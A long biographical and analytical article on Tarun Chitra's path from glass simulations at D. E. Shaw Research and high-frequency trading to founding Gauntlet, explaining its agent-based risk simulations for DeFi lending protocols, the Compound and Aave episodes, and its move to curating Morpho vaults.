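# Tarun Chitra: from physics and D. E. Shaw Research to founding Gauntlet

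## Physics, custom supercomputers and trading, to 2018

Tarun Chitra is the co-founder and chief executive of Gauntlet, a company that models and manages financial risk on blockchains. He previously simulated the motion of molecules at a private research laboratory in New York, then worked for a high-frequency trading firm.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, with no bank or other central party in charge. New transactions enter the record in batches called blocks. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry would change every later fingerprint, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. A blockchain's protocol is the published rules and code that run it.

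Someone has to add the next block, and whoever controls that step could leave out payments or spend the same money twice. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, handles this by mining. A miner attaches an arbitrary number to a proposed block and computes the fingerprint, then repeats this with new numbers until a fingerprint falls below a target that the protocol sets. Finding such a number takes an enormous number of guesses, but checking it takes one calculation. The successful miner collects newly created bitcoin. Because mining repeats a single fixed calculation, a chip that can do only that calculation, called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), far outperforms a general-purpose processor.

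Proof of stake replaces the guessing with a deposit. Participants lock up tokens, the blockchain's own currency, and the protocol picks among them to add blocks, usually in proportion to how much each has locked up. Those who break the rules can lose their tokens. Some blockchains also run programs that lend, trade and provide other financial services, known together as decentralized finance, or DeFi. A DeFi lending program can hold a borrower's collateral and automatically sell it when its value falls too far.

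Chitra earned two bachelor's degrees from Cornell University, in mathematics and applied engineering physics, according to Blockworks' *Tarun Chitra*, a speaker biography. He worked on string theory as an undergraduate and, according to a profile in Vice, also studied art history. In Wellfound's *Tarun Chitra*, a career profile that the site marks as unverified, he lists twelve graduate-level classes in fields including quantum field theory, general relativity and probability. He also lists a six-month internship in computational biology at the drug company AstraZeneca in 2008 and 2009.

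### Molecular dynamics at D. E. Shaw Research

According to the same profile, Chitra worked at D. E. Shaw Research from 2011 to 2016, first as a scientific associate and from 2015 as a scientific programmer. The laboratory, which works on biochemistry and drug discovery, is a separate company from the D. E. Shaw group, a large hedge fund with the same founder. Its job-board profile, Chemistry World's *D. E. Shaw Research*, calls it "an independent research laboratory". According to the laboratory's own *Who We Are*, David E. Shaw, who founded the group, is also the laboratory's chief scientist. A manager who later became the group's chief operating officer also once shared responsibility for the operations of D. E. Shaw Research, LLC, according to Milken Institute's *Eddie Fishman*. When asked on the blockchain podcast Epicenter whether the two were the same company, however, Chitra said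 that they basically were, and that the laboratory was a branch of the investment group.

Its main tool is molecular dynamics, which computes how atoms move by calculating the forces between them over many tiny time steps. At each step the program adds up the pushes and pulls on every atom, from its chemical bonds, from electric charge and from the short-range forces between neighbours. It then moves each atom according to Newton's second law. In one standard scheme the new position follows from the last two positions and the current force:

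$$x(t+\Delta t) \approx 2x(t) - x(t-\Delta t) + \frac{F(t)}{m}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $x$ is the atom's position, $m$ its mass, $F$ the force on it and $\Delta t$ the length of the step. The step must be much shorter than the fastest vibration in the molecule, so in practice it is one or two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). At two femtoseconds a step, simulating one millisecond of molecular motion takes 500 billion steps.

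Those steps have to run in order, because each one starts from the result of the last. Extra processors can therefore only speed up each step, and they soon spend more time exchanging atom positions than calculating. For this reason, the laboratory's supercomputer, Anton, runs entirely on custom chips (ASICs). Dedicated circuits on each chip calculate the forces between pairs of atoms, and a fast network links the chips in a three-dimensional grid.

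Chitra told Epicenter that the idea went back to Shaw's academic work in the 1980s on unconventional computer designs. He said that around 2004 Shaw proved that a calculation shared among ordinary processors always takes some minimum time, however many are used, while on certain other designs the time shrinks toward zero as processors are added. The time approaches zero only in an idealized limit, since signals need time to cross a real machine, but the measured gains were large. D. E. Shaw Research says in *Core Technologies* that each of Anton's three generations was roughly 100 times as fast as the fastest general-purpose supercomputer of its day. Shaw, Grossman and colleagues (2014) reported in *Anton 2* that the machine simulated 85 microseconds per day for a standard test system of 23,558 atoms, 180 times faster than any general-purpose machine.

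### What the glass simulations found

Most of the laboratory's publications concern proteins and drugs, but Chitra worked on glass. A liquid that cools below its freezing point without forming crystals is called a supercooled liquid. As it cools further, its molecules move more and more slowly, until they no longer rearrange on any timescale an observer would wait for. It is then a glass, with the disordered structure of a liquid and the stiffness of a solid. The puzzle is that the arrangement of the molecules hardly changes during this cooling, even though the time they need to rearrange can grow by a factor of many billions.

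Part of the puzzle is dynamic heterogeneity, in which neighbouring patches of the same liquid relax at very different speeds. Relaxation is the loss of correlation with an earlier state, such as the direction a molecule was pointing. If every molecule relaxed at a single rate, the correlation would decay exponentially, as $e^{-t/\tau}$, with one time constant $\tau$. Supercooled liquids instead show a stretched curve with a long tail. A mixture of fast and slow patches would produce such a curve, but so would identical molecules that each relax in a complicated way. The average curve is consistent with both explanations, but a simulation can distinguish them because it tracks every molecule.

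Chitra's Wellfound profile describes the project as a study of the transition from supercooled liquid to glass, using Anton and graphics processors. It led to one published paper, a 2013 article in *The Journal of Physical Chemistry B* about how molecules of ortho-terphenyl rotate. Ortho-terphenyl is a small molecule of three linked carbon rings and a standard test material for glass research. The article's subtitle describes the aim as using atomistic simulations "to bridge theory and experiment". Chitra is the second of six authors, and the article is Chitra's only entry between 2008 and 2025 in *Resources*, D. E. Shaw Research's publication list. A co-author, John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, according to Science Friday's *John Jumper*.

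The gap that needed bridging lies around this liquid's crossover temperature, about 290 kelvin (17 °C). One leading theory works above it and another below it, but both fail close to it. Simulations had rarely reached the cold side because the motion there is so slow, but the 2013 simulations did. According to Kaur and Berg (2021), in *A jump-precursor state emerges below the crossover temperature in supercooled o-terphenyl*, the model reproduced a range of measured properties of the real liquid and showed the relaxation curve becoming much more stretched as the temperature fell below the crossover.

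Kaur and Berg, two chemists at the University of South Carolina, reanalysed those simulations with new statistical methods, and their figures show the scale. The model held 800 molecules of 32 atoms each, close in size to the Anton 2 test case. A molecule took about 0.1 microseconds to lose its orientation at 290 kelvin and about 15 microseconds at 272.5 kelvin. The colder run covered 2.77 milliseconds, so that this could be observed many times. At the test-case speed, the colder run would take about a month, and on a machine 180 times slower it would take about sixteen years.

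To tell whether the spread in relaxation rates came from patches or from complicated molecules, Kaur and Berg measured the relaxation of the same molecules twice in succession. If a molecule that was slow the first time is slow again, the differences between molecules are real. By this measure, heterogeneity accounted for 83 percent of the spread at 290 kelvin and 89 percent at 272.5 kelvin. The patches were therefore well established by the crossover and must form at some higher temperature, so they don't first appear exactly where the theories fail. They lasted longer in the cold. At 290 kelvin a patch changed its speed before its molecules had finished turning, and at 272.5 kelvin both took about the same time.

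The reanalysis also produced a new finding about how the molecules rotate. At the colder temperature, a molecule sat in a tight cage of neighbours and wobbled by up to about 10 degrees. The cage then loosened, allowing about 27 degrees, and the molecule jumped to a new orientation only from this looser cage. Kaur and Berg, who were outside chemists, made this finding eight years later using data that Chitra had helped to produce.

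Chitra's machine learning work is less well documented. He writes on Wellfound that the glass project led him to new uses of persistent homology and online learning for analysing long records of many changing quantities. Persistent homology tracks which clusters and holes in a cloud of data points survive at increasingly coarse scales. Online learning updates a model with each new observation instead of waiting for the full data set. The laboratory's list shows nothing under his name on either technique.

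From 2015 to 2016, he worked on hyperparameter optimization and new machine-learning uses for Anton. Hyperparameters are settings that an engineer chooses before training a model, such as how large a correction it makes after each error. Testing one combination can require retraining the whole model, so the goal is to find good settings in few trials and make each trial fast. The laboratory published a paper on the subject in 2020, but Chitra is not among its nine authors, and no public source connects it to his work there.

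### The delayed chips

Chitra traces his interest in Bitcoin to a late delivery, a recollection he shares most fully on Epicenter. The laboratory needed about 10,000 chips, far fewer than Apple, Intel or Samsung would order, so it bought leftover capacity. Chip factories print many chips on one disc of silicon, and when a big customer does not fill the disc, the factory auctions the remaining space. Chitra recalls that in 2011 hardly anyone else was bidding except the occasional telecommunications company.

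The laboratory won an auction and put about $25 million in escrow. The supplier then stopped replying. The money stayed in escrow for about six months before the supplier offered an apology, a place in the next production run and a 10 percent discount. Chitra says a Bitcoin mining company had gone to the supplier after the auction closed and offered to pay whatever it took to have its machines by a certain date. Both firms were in Taiwan, and he guesses they knew each other. He connects the miner with the business that became Avalon, an early maker of mining ASICs.

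The story's reliability is hard to judge. It also appears in Stanford Law School's *Tarun Chitra*, a conference biography, and in the episode outline of CDPod's *Building the Future*, another podcast interview, but neither a speaker's biography nor a second interview is independent confirmation. The biography dates the delay to 2011, while on Epicenter Chitra spoke of 2011 and 2012. The later year fits better, since Avalon delivered its first ASIC machines only in early 2013. The core of the story is still plausible, because miners were starting to order custom chips in those years and a small customer buying leftover space would have been easy to push aside.

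Chitra began mining bitcoin himself after the delay. In 2013 he sold all his bitcoin because he expected the price to collapse and Bitcoin to turn out to be a Ponzi scheme. He now calls that decision very dumb.

He kept reading, partly because running Anton had made him think about how large numbers of machines coordinate. He had been, by his own description, close to a Bitcoin purist until a paper changed his mind. It described a rule called GHOST, which early designs of the Ethereum blockchain adopted. When two miners finish blocks at nearly the same moment, the chain forks, and the network needs a rule for choosing a branch. Bitcoin follows the branch with the most work in a single line. If blocks come faster, forks multiply and more honest work ends up on side branches, which Bitcoin's rule ignores. Suppose honest miners produce six blocks but network delays leave only three of them in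 a line, while an attacker secretly builds a line of four. Bitcoin's rule would choose the attacker's branch. GHOST counts all the blocks that descend from each side of the fork, six against four, and chooses the honest side. Chitra was impressed that the paper dealt with incentives, network delays and the practical design of the software together.

### Trading against models of competitors

From 2016 to 2018 Chitra did quantitative research and development at Vatic Labs, a high-frequency trading firm. High-frequency trading is automated, and very small differences in speed decide who profits. On Epicenter he described his team's method without naming the firm, though the dates point to Vatic. The team built models of its own trading strategies and its competitors', let them trade against each other, and adjusted its own to do better. Chitra compared this to AlphaGo, a Go program by the AI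 company DeepMind that improved by playing against versions of itself.

The usual alternative is to replay recorded prices and see what a strategy would have earned. But the other traders in a replay cannot react, whereas in a live market they notice a profitable strategy and respond. Running models against models includes those reactions, but it also introduces a source of error that Chitra had not faced with molecules. The forces between atoms follow physical law, and a simulation of ortho-terphenyl can be checked against the real liquid. A competitor's strategy is secret, so the model of it is a guess, and tuning against a bad guess can produce a strategy that wins only in the simulation. Chitra gave no figures for how well the method worked at the firm.

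While working in trading, Chitra read the paper behind Algorand, a proof-of-stake blockchain. Algorand chooses who adds blocks by a lottery in which each participant privately draws a random number and can later prove the draw was fair. Chitra admired the cryptography, which he had to read older papers to follow, but the economics bothered him. A Bitcoin miner burns electricity, an irreversible cost outside the system. In proof of stake, the security comes from locked tokens whose value depends on the market. To Chitra this looked like a derivative, a contract whose worth depends on the price of something else. He was surprised that the people designing these systems had given so little thought to the financial side.

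In 2017, as interest in cryptocurrencies surged, he started writing simulations of blockchains in his spare time, borrowing from what he did at work. He asked the teams behind several new blockchains whether anyone was doing this kind of financial modelling for them. In 2018 he left trading to do it as a consultant, and that work grew into Gauntlet.

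## The founding of Gauntlet and how its simulations work, 2018 to 2021

Chitra's consulting clients were teams building new blockchains. Each team had to choose numbers for its protocol, such as the reward for locking up tokens and the penalty for going offline, with little idea how people trying to make money would respond. According to Gauntlet's *The Power of Statistics and Simulations in Crypto*, cryptocurrency exchanges also began approaching him in 2017. He raised venture capital in 2018, and the company launched in late August of that year, as he told the podcast Unchained (2019). First Round, a venture firm and early Uber backer, led the investment, and several crypto funds joined.

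Rei Chiang co-founded the company and became its chief technology officer. Gauntlet's *Our Team* page lists his earlier jobs at two trading firms, GETCO and 3Red, and in Uber's self-driving car unit. Chitra said on Unchained that Chiang worked on self-driving cars at Uber, but on Epicenter he said Chiang designed incentives for drivers there. The team page lists both simulation and marketplace design as Chiang's fields, so he may well have done both.

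John Morrow, the first chief operating officer, had worked at Goldman Sachs, Microsoft and Gigster, where he managed a marketplace for freelancers. Blockworks' *John Morrow* calls him a co-founder. Gauntlet's own history names only Chitra and Chiang as co-founders, but says they recruited Morrow before they officially started the company.

### From consensus to lending

Gauntlet's first simulations concerned liveness, a blockchain's ability to keep agreeing on new blocks. Chitra had noticed that papers on proof of stake defined liveness in ways that sound alike but are not mathematically equivalent. Many also assumed that messages arrive within some fixed time. On a real network, that time depends on which computers connect to which, and Chitra thought only simulation could determine it.

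One of the Epicenter hosts gave an example from Tendermint, a consensus system he knew well. Its computers wait one second for agreement on a block. If they don't reach it, they try again with a wait of 1.25 seconds, then 1.5, and so on. The host said the developers had chosen these numbers arbitrarily. Too long a wait slows down every block, while too short a wait forces unnecessary rounds. Gauntlet would simulate many blocks and count the rounds each one took, while varying the network's layout and the mix of participants. Some participants would often drop offline, some would deliberately send bad messages, and some large block producers would flood the network to get their own blocks in first.

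The team also took up financial questions in February 2019, when it answered a request for information about Ethereum from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. In *CFTC RFI on Crypto-asset Mechanics and Markets*, Chiang, Chitra and colleagues (2019) described how an outside market could make an attack profitable. Someone who controls most of a proof-of-stake network can spend the same coins twice, but the attack frightens the market and the attacker's own locked tokens lose value. If the double spend brings in $50 million and the tokens lose $200 million, the attacker loses $150 million. But if the attacker has first bought options that pay $300 million when the price falls, the attack earns $150 million, less the cost of the options. They argued that regulators and developers needed agent-based simulation because such scenarios are too many to list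 and too hard to reason about from first principles.

Simulation work on proof of stake turned out to be slow. Chitra told Epicenter that simulation works best when someone makes a prediction, changes the system, watches what happens and corrects the model. The teams running base blockchains were cautious about changing them, and he thought they should be. DeFi developers changed their protocols quickly, and in his view recklessly, and every change produced new data. By September 2020 Gauntlet was working almost entirely on DeFi protocols on Ethereum.

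### Building a simulated user

In an agent-based simulation, many simulated users act on one another and on a system. Each of Gauntlet's agents has a value function, which scores how good an outcome would be based on what the agent can observe, and a decision rule, which uses the score to choose an action. Chitra's simplest example on Unchained was a miner who can mine any of three currencies. The value function takes the market prices, the miner's computing power, the electricity bill and the cost of switching, and returns the dollars the miner can expect from each way of dividing the machines among the currencies. The decision rule picks the most profitable division.

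Analysts base some value functions on past transactions. These are public on a blockchain, so the analysts can follow one address over months and infer what its owner was trying to achieve. For other agents, they leave the function adjustable. One setting might run from 0, for a user who avoids all risk, to 1, for a gambler, and another might control how much the user prefers fast growth to safe growth. The analysts then step through the whole range and record how the protocol behaves at each point.

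These agents act on the protocol's real code. They send their actions through a harness, a layer of software that Gauntlet builds around the code and that Chitra likened to the program that trained AlphaGo. He had learned why the real code matters in trading, where a strategy that was profitable on paper could lose money because an exchange stored its numbers with only 18 bits of precision. A simplified mathematical model of the exchange would have left that out. Running the real code confines errors to the models of the users, but it is slow, so Gauntlet wrote its own version of the Ethereum software. The analysts control every participant in a simulation, so they can skip much of the cryptography that protects a live network from strangers. In 2019 Chitra said the system could run thousands of simple agents through hundreds of thousands of blocks in a couple of minutes.

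The analysts repeat the simulation many times with different prices, network delays and mixes of users, and study the spread of outcomes. Chitra compared this to insurance. An insurer may make money on its average customer and still go bankrupt over one enormous claim, so it has to study the whole distribution. Similarly, a lending protocol that stays solvent on 99 days out of 100 can still lose its depositors' money.

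The last step is to compare the results with the live system. If the simulated fees or mining power don't match the real ones, the analysts add what the agents are missing and run the model again. Chitra's trading team had corrected its models of competitors in the same way, though he admitted that feedback comes more slowly from a blockchain than from a market.

### How many ways to be rational

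Designers of blockchain protocols often sort participants into three types. Byzantine participants may break the rules, altruistic ones always follow them, and rational ones do whatever benefits them. Chitra objected on Epicenter that these categories are not comparable. He described altruistic behaviour as a single fixed strategy and Byzantine behaviour as random choice, so one simple rule covers each. But a rational participant watches the system and adapts, and infinitely many functions could describe what such a participant wants.

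A formal proof has to pick one. A common choice is quasi-linear utility:

$$u = v(x) - p$$

Here $v(x)$ is what the outcome $x$ is worth to the user, in money, and $p$ is what the user pays for it. Under this formula, a certain loss of $10 is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000. Many real borrowers would prefer the certain loss, and some gamblers would prefer the risk. A theorem about quasi-linear users may be correct without applying to either group. Chitra complained that most people who claim to have analysed a protocol under rational behaviour have considered only one narrow kind of rational behaviour.

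He was less fair to the Byzantine category. In computer science, a Byzantine participant can do anything, including the most damaging thing possible. A proof of Byzantine fault tolerance covers every such behaviour as long as the misbehaving share of participants stays below a limit, often one third, and no simulation offers that guarantee. The argument about rationality does hold against economic proofs, which have to assume something about what people want.

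Chitra raised his objection to the three categories when an Epicenter host asked how Gauntlet could know that it had modelled every kind of user. The host gave an example from the month before. Users of the Synthetix protocol lock up its token, SNX, as collateral and create a dollar-pegged token against it. In August 2020 a new project called Yam began rewarding people who deposited SNX, and they deposited about a million SNX. The host asked who could have predicted that.

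Chitra agreed that nobody would have foreseen what happened with Yam, and he acknowledged that a simulation can never be perfect. But Gauntlet could study the episode afterward. Some holders had created dollars against their SNX, used them to buy more SNX and deposited that in Yam. The system nominally held collateral worth 700 percent of its debts, but the real cushion was much thinner because some of the demand for SNX came from money borrowed against SNX. Gauntlet could add an agent that behaved this way and test other protocols against it. Chitra compared the process to a security audit. Auditors would ideally use formal verification, a mathematical proof that code does what its specification requires, but they mostly check the code against a growing list of things that have gone wrong before.

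The comparison is a good one, and an audit that catches only known kinds of bug is still worth having. But if simulation has the same limit, most of the objection holds. A behaviour enters the library only after somebody has tried it, so the first protocol it hits gets no protection. Users also keep inventing strategies, whereas audited code stays the same. The CFTC letter had argued for simulation because nobody could list all the dangerous scenarios, but the same difficulty limits simulation. Agents can combine in ways their programmers did not foresee, which is an advantage over a written list, but people still have to decide which agents to include.

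Chitra said that Gauntlet could tell voters that a change would raise the chance of collapse to, for example, 5 percent, plus or minus 0.2. That margin covers chance variation among the agents in the model, but not the error from leaving out a type of user. Chitra acknowledged this limit in the same interview, saying that simulation "tells you when you're wrong, it doesn't tell you you're right".

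### How a loan on a blockchain goes bad

Lending suited the method because a lending protocol's safety depends on strangers acting for profit at the right moment. Borrowers are anonymous and cannot be sued, so the protocol lends only against collateral worth more than the loan. Borrowers accept these terms because they want dollars to spend or invest without selling their cryptocurrency.

Suppose a borrower deposits $150 of ether, Ethereum's currency, and borrows $100. The protocol counts 80 percent of the collateral's value toward the loan. If the ether's value falls below $125, that 80 percent no longer covers the debt, and the protocol allows liquidation, the forced sale of the collateral. A sale at $125 repays the loan in full only if thin markets and fees take no more than 20 percent of the proceeds. If the price drops 40 percent before anyone acts, the ether is worth $90, and selling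 all of it at that price still leaves $10 unpaid. This shortfall, called bad debt, is a loss for the people whose deposits the protocol lent out.

Compound, a large lending protocol on Ethereum, relied on outsiders called liquidators instead of selling the collateral itself. A liquidator repaid part of a borrower's debt and received collateral worth 5 percent more than the payment. Suppose the ether in the example has slipped to $124 and a liquidator repays $50, half the loan, and takes $52.50 of ether. The borrower now owes $50 against $71.50 of collateral. The loan is safe again because the debt is below 80 percent of the collateral's value, which is $57.20.

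The liquidator has $2.50 to cover her costs. If selling the ether would cost her more than that, she leaves the loan alone, and the collateral can keep losing value.

### The 2020 study of Compound

Compound commissioned Gauntlet to test whether liquidators would keep up as the protocol grew, according to The Block's *DeFi startup Compound commissions stress test to simulate default risks*. Gauntlet published the results on 29 February 2020 as *Compound Market Risk Assessment*, and its researchers presented them at an academic workshop that May. In *An Analysis of the Market Risk to Participants in the Compound Protocol*, Kao, Chitra and colleagues (2020) ran agents against Compound's real contracts. The simulated borrowers posted ether and borrowed DAI, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, and the researchers set their appetite for risk from Compound's transaction history. The protocol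 let borrowers take loans worth up to 75 percent of their ether and paid liquidators the 5 percent bonus.

Every liquidator in the model sold the collateral at once on a large exchange. Kao and colleagues chose this as the worst case, because a wave of immediate selling does the most damage to the price a seller gets. They call that damage slippage and model it as

$$\Delta p(q) = I\sigma q$$

where $q$ is the amount of ether sold, $\sigma$ is the volatility (how widely the price typically swings in a day) and $I$ is a constant that they estimated from an exchange's order book. Slippage is a loss on each unit, so the total loss is $I\sigma q^2$. Doubling the sale doubles the liquidator's bonus and quadruples the slippage. If the bonus is a share $b$ of the collateral's value and $p$ is the price, then, leaving fees aside, the most profitable amount to sell is

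$$q^* = \frac{b\,p}{2I\sigma}$$

When volatility doubles, each liquidator wants to sell half as much, just when more loans need liquidating. The purpose of the study was to find the point at which this effect overwhelms the protocol.

The researchers varied ether's volatility and the total debt. They measured the debt against ether's daily trading volume, which they conservatively estimated at $100 million. Compound's actual debt was about $25 million. Ether's daily volatility was then about 3 percent, and its record high, from August 2017, was about 20 percent. For each combination, the researchers simulated one day thirty times and counted a run as a failure if more than 1 percent of the debt ended the day with too little collateral to repay it.

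With $50 million of debt, slippage took a little over 10 percent of liquidators' revenue at 3 percent volatility and more than 30 percent at 50 percent. At 20 percent volatility and $100 million of debt or more, liquidators had not finished liquidating a few risky loans by the end of the day, but the collateral still covered every loan. The protocol stayed safe up to 35 percent volatility as long as the debt was below the daily trading volume. At 45 percent, some depositors might have been unable to withdraw. Kao and colleagues concluded that Compound could grow to at least ten times its size with less than a 1 percent chance of default, provided ether was no more volatile than it had ever been.

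Thirty runs alone are too few to support that 1 percent figure. A protocol that failed 5 percent of the time would still get through thirty runs without a failure about one time in five. It takes roughly 300 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The runs at neighbouring settings add some support, particularly the clean ones at higher volatility, but the paper doesn't include a calculation that combines them.

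The assumptions about prices matter more. The simulated price followed geometric Brownian motion, the standard textbook model of a random price:

$$dS = \mu S\,dt + \sigma S\,dW$$

$S$ is the price, $\mu$ its average drift and $dW$ a small random shock. This price moves continuously, so a loan always passes through the zone where liquidation is profitable before its collateral is worth less than the debt. In the example above, the ether would pass through every value between $125 and $90. The simulated liquidators also check every loan continuously, so the dangerous case, in which the price drops 40 percent before anyone acts, hardly arises. The paper also lists cascades, in which forced sales push the price down and set off more forced sales, as one of the three main risks. But in the model as described, selling is a cost to the liquidator while the market price follows its own random path,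 so one liquidation has no clear way to cause the next.

The model also held transaction fees constant, but fees change in a crash. On 12 March 2020, less than two weeks after Gauntlet published the assessment, ether lost more than 40 percent of its value in a day and Ethereum's fees jumped as traders competed to get their transactions through. Liquidators don't always act promptly either. In a 2025 proposal to Compound's voters, Gauntlet reported that ether-based collateral on a later version of the protocol had gone unsold for long periods during a downturn that February.

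Kao and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They studied only one kind of collateral, the most liquid, and left out the risk that a solvent protocol runs short of cash because borrowers have taken out most of the deposits. Within those limits the study is useful, mainly because it shows that the quantity to watch is the size of the debt relative to the market in which liquidators must sell. It does not prove that the protocol is safe, though CoinDesk's *Tarun Chitra* (2023), a conference biography, credits Chitra with the first peer-reviewed papers "proving the economic security properties of Uniswap and Compound".

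Others took up the approach. In *Market risk assessment* (2022), Chaudhary and Pinna simulated a lending protocol called 0VIX with several kinds of collateral at once and estimated its default risk at below 0.1 percent, even if hourly volatility rose more than tenfold. Chainrisk, a competitor of Gauntlet, used agent-based simulation in its *Compound V3 Economic Audit Report* (2024). This adoption shows that protocols wanted this kind of analysis, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

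### From reports to votes

In 2019 Chitra planned to sell simulation as a subscription service, where developers would upload their code and choose agents from a library. Gauntlet instead spent much of 2020 writing assessments for protocols, as a security auditor would. It turned its results into public grades for lending protocols, announced them in *Risk Scores for DeFi Alpha Release*, and published them with the data site DeFi Pulse. Gauntlet's *Aave Market Risk Assessment* (2021) applied the approach used for Compound to another large lender. In October 2020 the company raised a further $4.3 million in a round led by the crypto investment firm Paradigm, according to The Block's *Gauntlet Network raises $4.3 million in new funding* (2020).

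A one-off assessment goes out of date as soon as the market changes. On many DeFi protocols, holders of a governance token can respond by voting on settings such as how much of each collateral's value to count. Chitra wanted to show them simulations before each vote. If someone proposed lending more against bitcoin on Compound, Gauntlet would estimate the chance of default and the protocol's revenue before and after the change. He also planned software that would monitor the markets and submit proposals itself, with the protocols paying for the service.

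Chitra told Unchained in 2019 that he wanted Gauntlet to be "a neutral third party, an independent source who owns no tokens". In September 2020 he described it to Epicenter as roughly the third-largest holder of Compound's governance token by votes. Holders can assign their votes to someone else and keep the tokens, so Gauntlet had not necessarily bought a stake. With those votes, however, it could help pass proposals whose risks it was also estimating.

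## From advising protocols to managing deposits, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022 Gauntlet raised $23.8 million at a $1 billion valuation. The fintech investor Ribbit Capital led the round, according to The Block's *Tarun Chitra's Gauntlet raises $125 million Series C* (2026). Gauntlet was still selling advice, and many of its clients were decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups of token holders who run a protocol and its treasury by voting. Gauntlet recommended settings, the holders voted on them, and the DAO paid an agreed fee.

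Gauntlet's best-known client was the lending protocol Aave, which it had advised since 2020. Aave suffered bad debt in November 2022. Gauntlet kept a reserve there, called the insolvency refund, which it had promised to hand over if that happened.

### The CRV loss

Over six days, one trader borrowed about 92 million CRV, the governance token of the exchange Curve, and sold it, hoping to buy it back for less. The trader put up about $63.6 million of USDC, a dollar-pegged token, as collateral. The debt grew because the price of the borrowed CRV rose, whereas loans usually go bad because the collateral loses value.

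Aave allowed liquidation once a debt reached 88 percent of the USDC backing it, according to Blockworks' *Feature or Flaw?*. With $63.6 million in collateral, that threshold was a debt of about $56 million, and a further rise of less than 14 percent in CRV would push the debt above the collateral. Liquidators also had to find CRV to repay the loan, and buying that much of a thinly traded token tends to raise its price further. Liquidators used up all the collateral and left about 2.65 million CRV unpaid, worth about $1.6 million at first and $1.88 million when CRV rose again.

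In 2022, Gauntlet and Llama, a firm that helped to manage Aave's treasury, gave their account of the loss in a proposal to Aave's voters, *[ARC] Repay excess debt in CRV market for Aave V2 ETH*. They pointed to earlier forum posts in which Gauntlet had described CRV as a potential risk, and said the loss was well within the projected value at risk, the level that a model expects losses to exceed only on rare days. The loss was small for a protocol holding over $5 billion. But even when a model is poor, nearly every day's loss falls below its value at risk, so staying within it is weak evidence that the forecast was right.

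They also explained why the settings had allowed the trade. This version of Aave set borrowing limits based on the collateral, regardless of which token the user borrowed. To make borrowing CRV safer, Aave would have had to let everyone borrow less against USDC, its most useful collateral. That is a fair defence of the 88 percent threshold, but it doesn't explain why CRV borrowing stayed open without a limit, since Aave could also shut a single market. Within a week, its voters froze CRV and 16 other markets, as The Defiant reported in *Aave Decommissions Low Liquidity Asset Pools To Protect Against Attacks*.

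Gauntlet lost some money along with Aave. Its reserve held staked Aave tokens worth about $308,000, or 16 percent of the bad debt, and the proposal left the rest to Aave's treasury. One forum member objected that a single wealthy depositor had supplied 86 percent of the CRV in the pool and could absorb the loss alone.

### Aera and the break with Aave

Chitra's next project was Aera, a protocol he launched in October 2023 to help DAOs manage their money better. A DAO with hundreds of millions of dollars could hire a few managers, who would act quickly but take control away from the members, or it could vote on every decision and act slowly. Aera was meant to avoid this choice by collecting portfolio advice from many outsiders, a design Chitra called "the future of the LLC". The Aera Foundation raised $8 million by selling its token in advance to Bain Capital Crypto, which led the round, and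 Jump Crypto, according to Weiss (2023), in *Jump Crypto and Bain Capital Crypto bet $8 million*.

Chitra later sounded much less hopeful about DAOs. He said in *DeFi veteran Gauntlet raises $125 million from Japanese financial giant SBI Holdings* (Weiss, 2026) that it had become clear by 2023 and 2024 that DAOs were inefficient at managing many DeFi assets. By then Gauntlet had found a business that did not depend on DAO votes.

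The change became public on 21 February 2024, when Morrow announced in *Gauntlet is leaving Aave* that the company was ending its $1.6 million-a-year contract. He blamed "inconsistent guidelines and unwritten objectives of the largest stakeholders" and compared Gauntlet's treatment with that of Chaos Labs, Aave's other risk adviser. When Gauntlet duplicated someone else's proposal, critics had called it a fiasco, though duplicates were common. They had also accused Gauntlet of moonlighting for a competitor when its researchers did an economic audit, while Chaos Labs went on to work with three protocols built from copies of Aave's code.

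Marc Zeller, who ran an influential group of Aave delegates, rejected the comparison. He said Chaos Labs was licensing its risk dashboard to other protocols, which was different from managing their risk. He added that Aave had paid Gauntlet more than $10 million over the years, and that no company valued at $1 billion would leave such a client without a better offer. Ernesto Boado, Aave's former chief technology officer, respected the decision but denied that Aave had mistreated Gauntlet. Nick Cannon, Gauntlet's vice president of growth, answered that the community wanted exclusivity from Gauntlet, according to CoinDesk (2024).

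Within days, Gauntlet announced that it would curate vaults on Morpho, a rival lending protocol. In Blockworks' *Gauntlet will become a Morpho Labs Risk Curator days after its fallout*, Morpho's chief executive, Paul Frambot, said Aave delegates had made clear during the last contract renewal that they did not want Gauntlet working with Morpho, which fits Cannon's complaint. He also called the move "a more scalable growth/revenue opportunity" for Gauntlet, which was Zeller's point.

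Several delegates suspected that Gauntlet had been negotiating with Morpho when it renewed with Aave in November 2023. Later in the thread *Gauntlet is leaving Aave*, Gauntlet called speculation about longer-term partnerships false, and its critics produced no document showing when the talks began. Gauntlet kept $266,667 for two months' work and returned about $269,000 from its $480,000 reserve. Some delegates wanted the whole reserve back because they thought the service had been poor, but Gauntlet refused.

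### How a vault works

Morpho divides lending into many separate markets. Each accepts one kind of collateral for loans in one currency and has its own liquidation threshold and its own oracle, a program that supplies the collateral's price. If the collateral in one market fails, only that market's lenders lose money.

Few depositors want to compare hundreds of markets, so most use a vault. A depositor puts in USDC, for example, and receives shares in the vault. The vault's code holds the deposits, but a curator decides which markets the vault may lend in, how much it may lend in each and how to divide the money among them.

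Morpho's *Resolv USDC* shows one of Gauntlet's vaults around March 2025. The vault held about $52 million and had lent almost all of it against tokens from one protocol, Resolv. About 55 percent went to borrowers who had posted USR, Resolv's dollar-pegged token, as collateral, and 26 percent went to a market for a related token. The other 19 percent went to borrowers who had posted RLP, the token that absorbs Resolv's losses first. The RLP loans paid the most, 9.34 percent a year compared with 7.72 percent on the USR loans, and Gauntlet had already reached its $9.96 million limit on them.

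The vault was earning 6.64 percent a year, and Gauntlet took a tenth of that as its performance fee, or about $350,000 a year on $52 million. At the same rates, Gauntlet would have needed about $240 million in its vaults to match Aave's $1.6 million. At $1.5 billion it would earn roughly $10 million. Fees and yields vary from vault to vault, but these estimates show why Frambot called the business scalable. Unlike an adviser's fee, which stays the same until the next contract, a curator's fee grows with deposits and yield.

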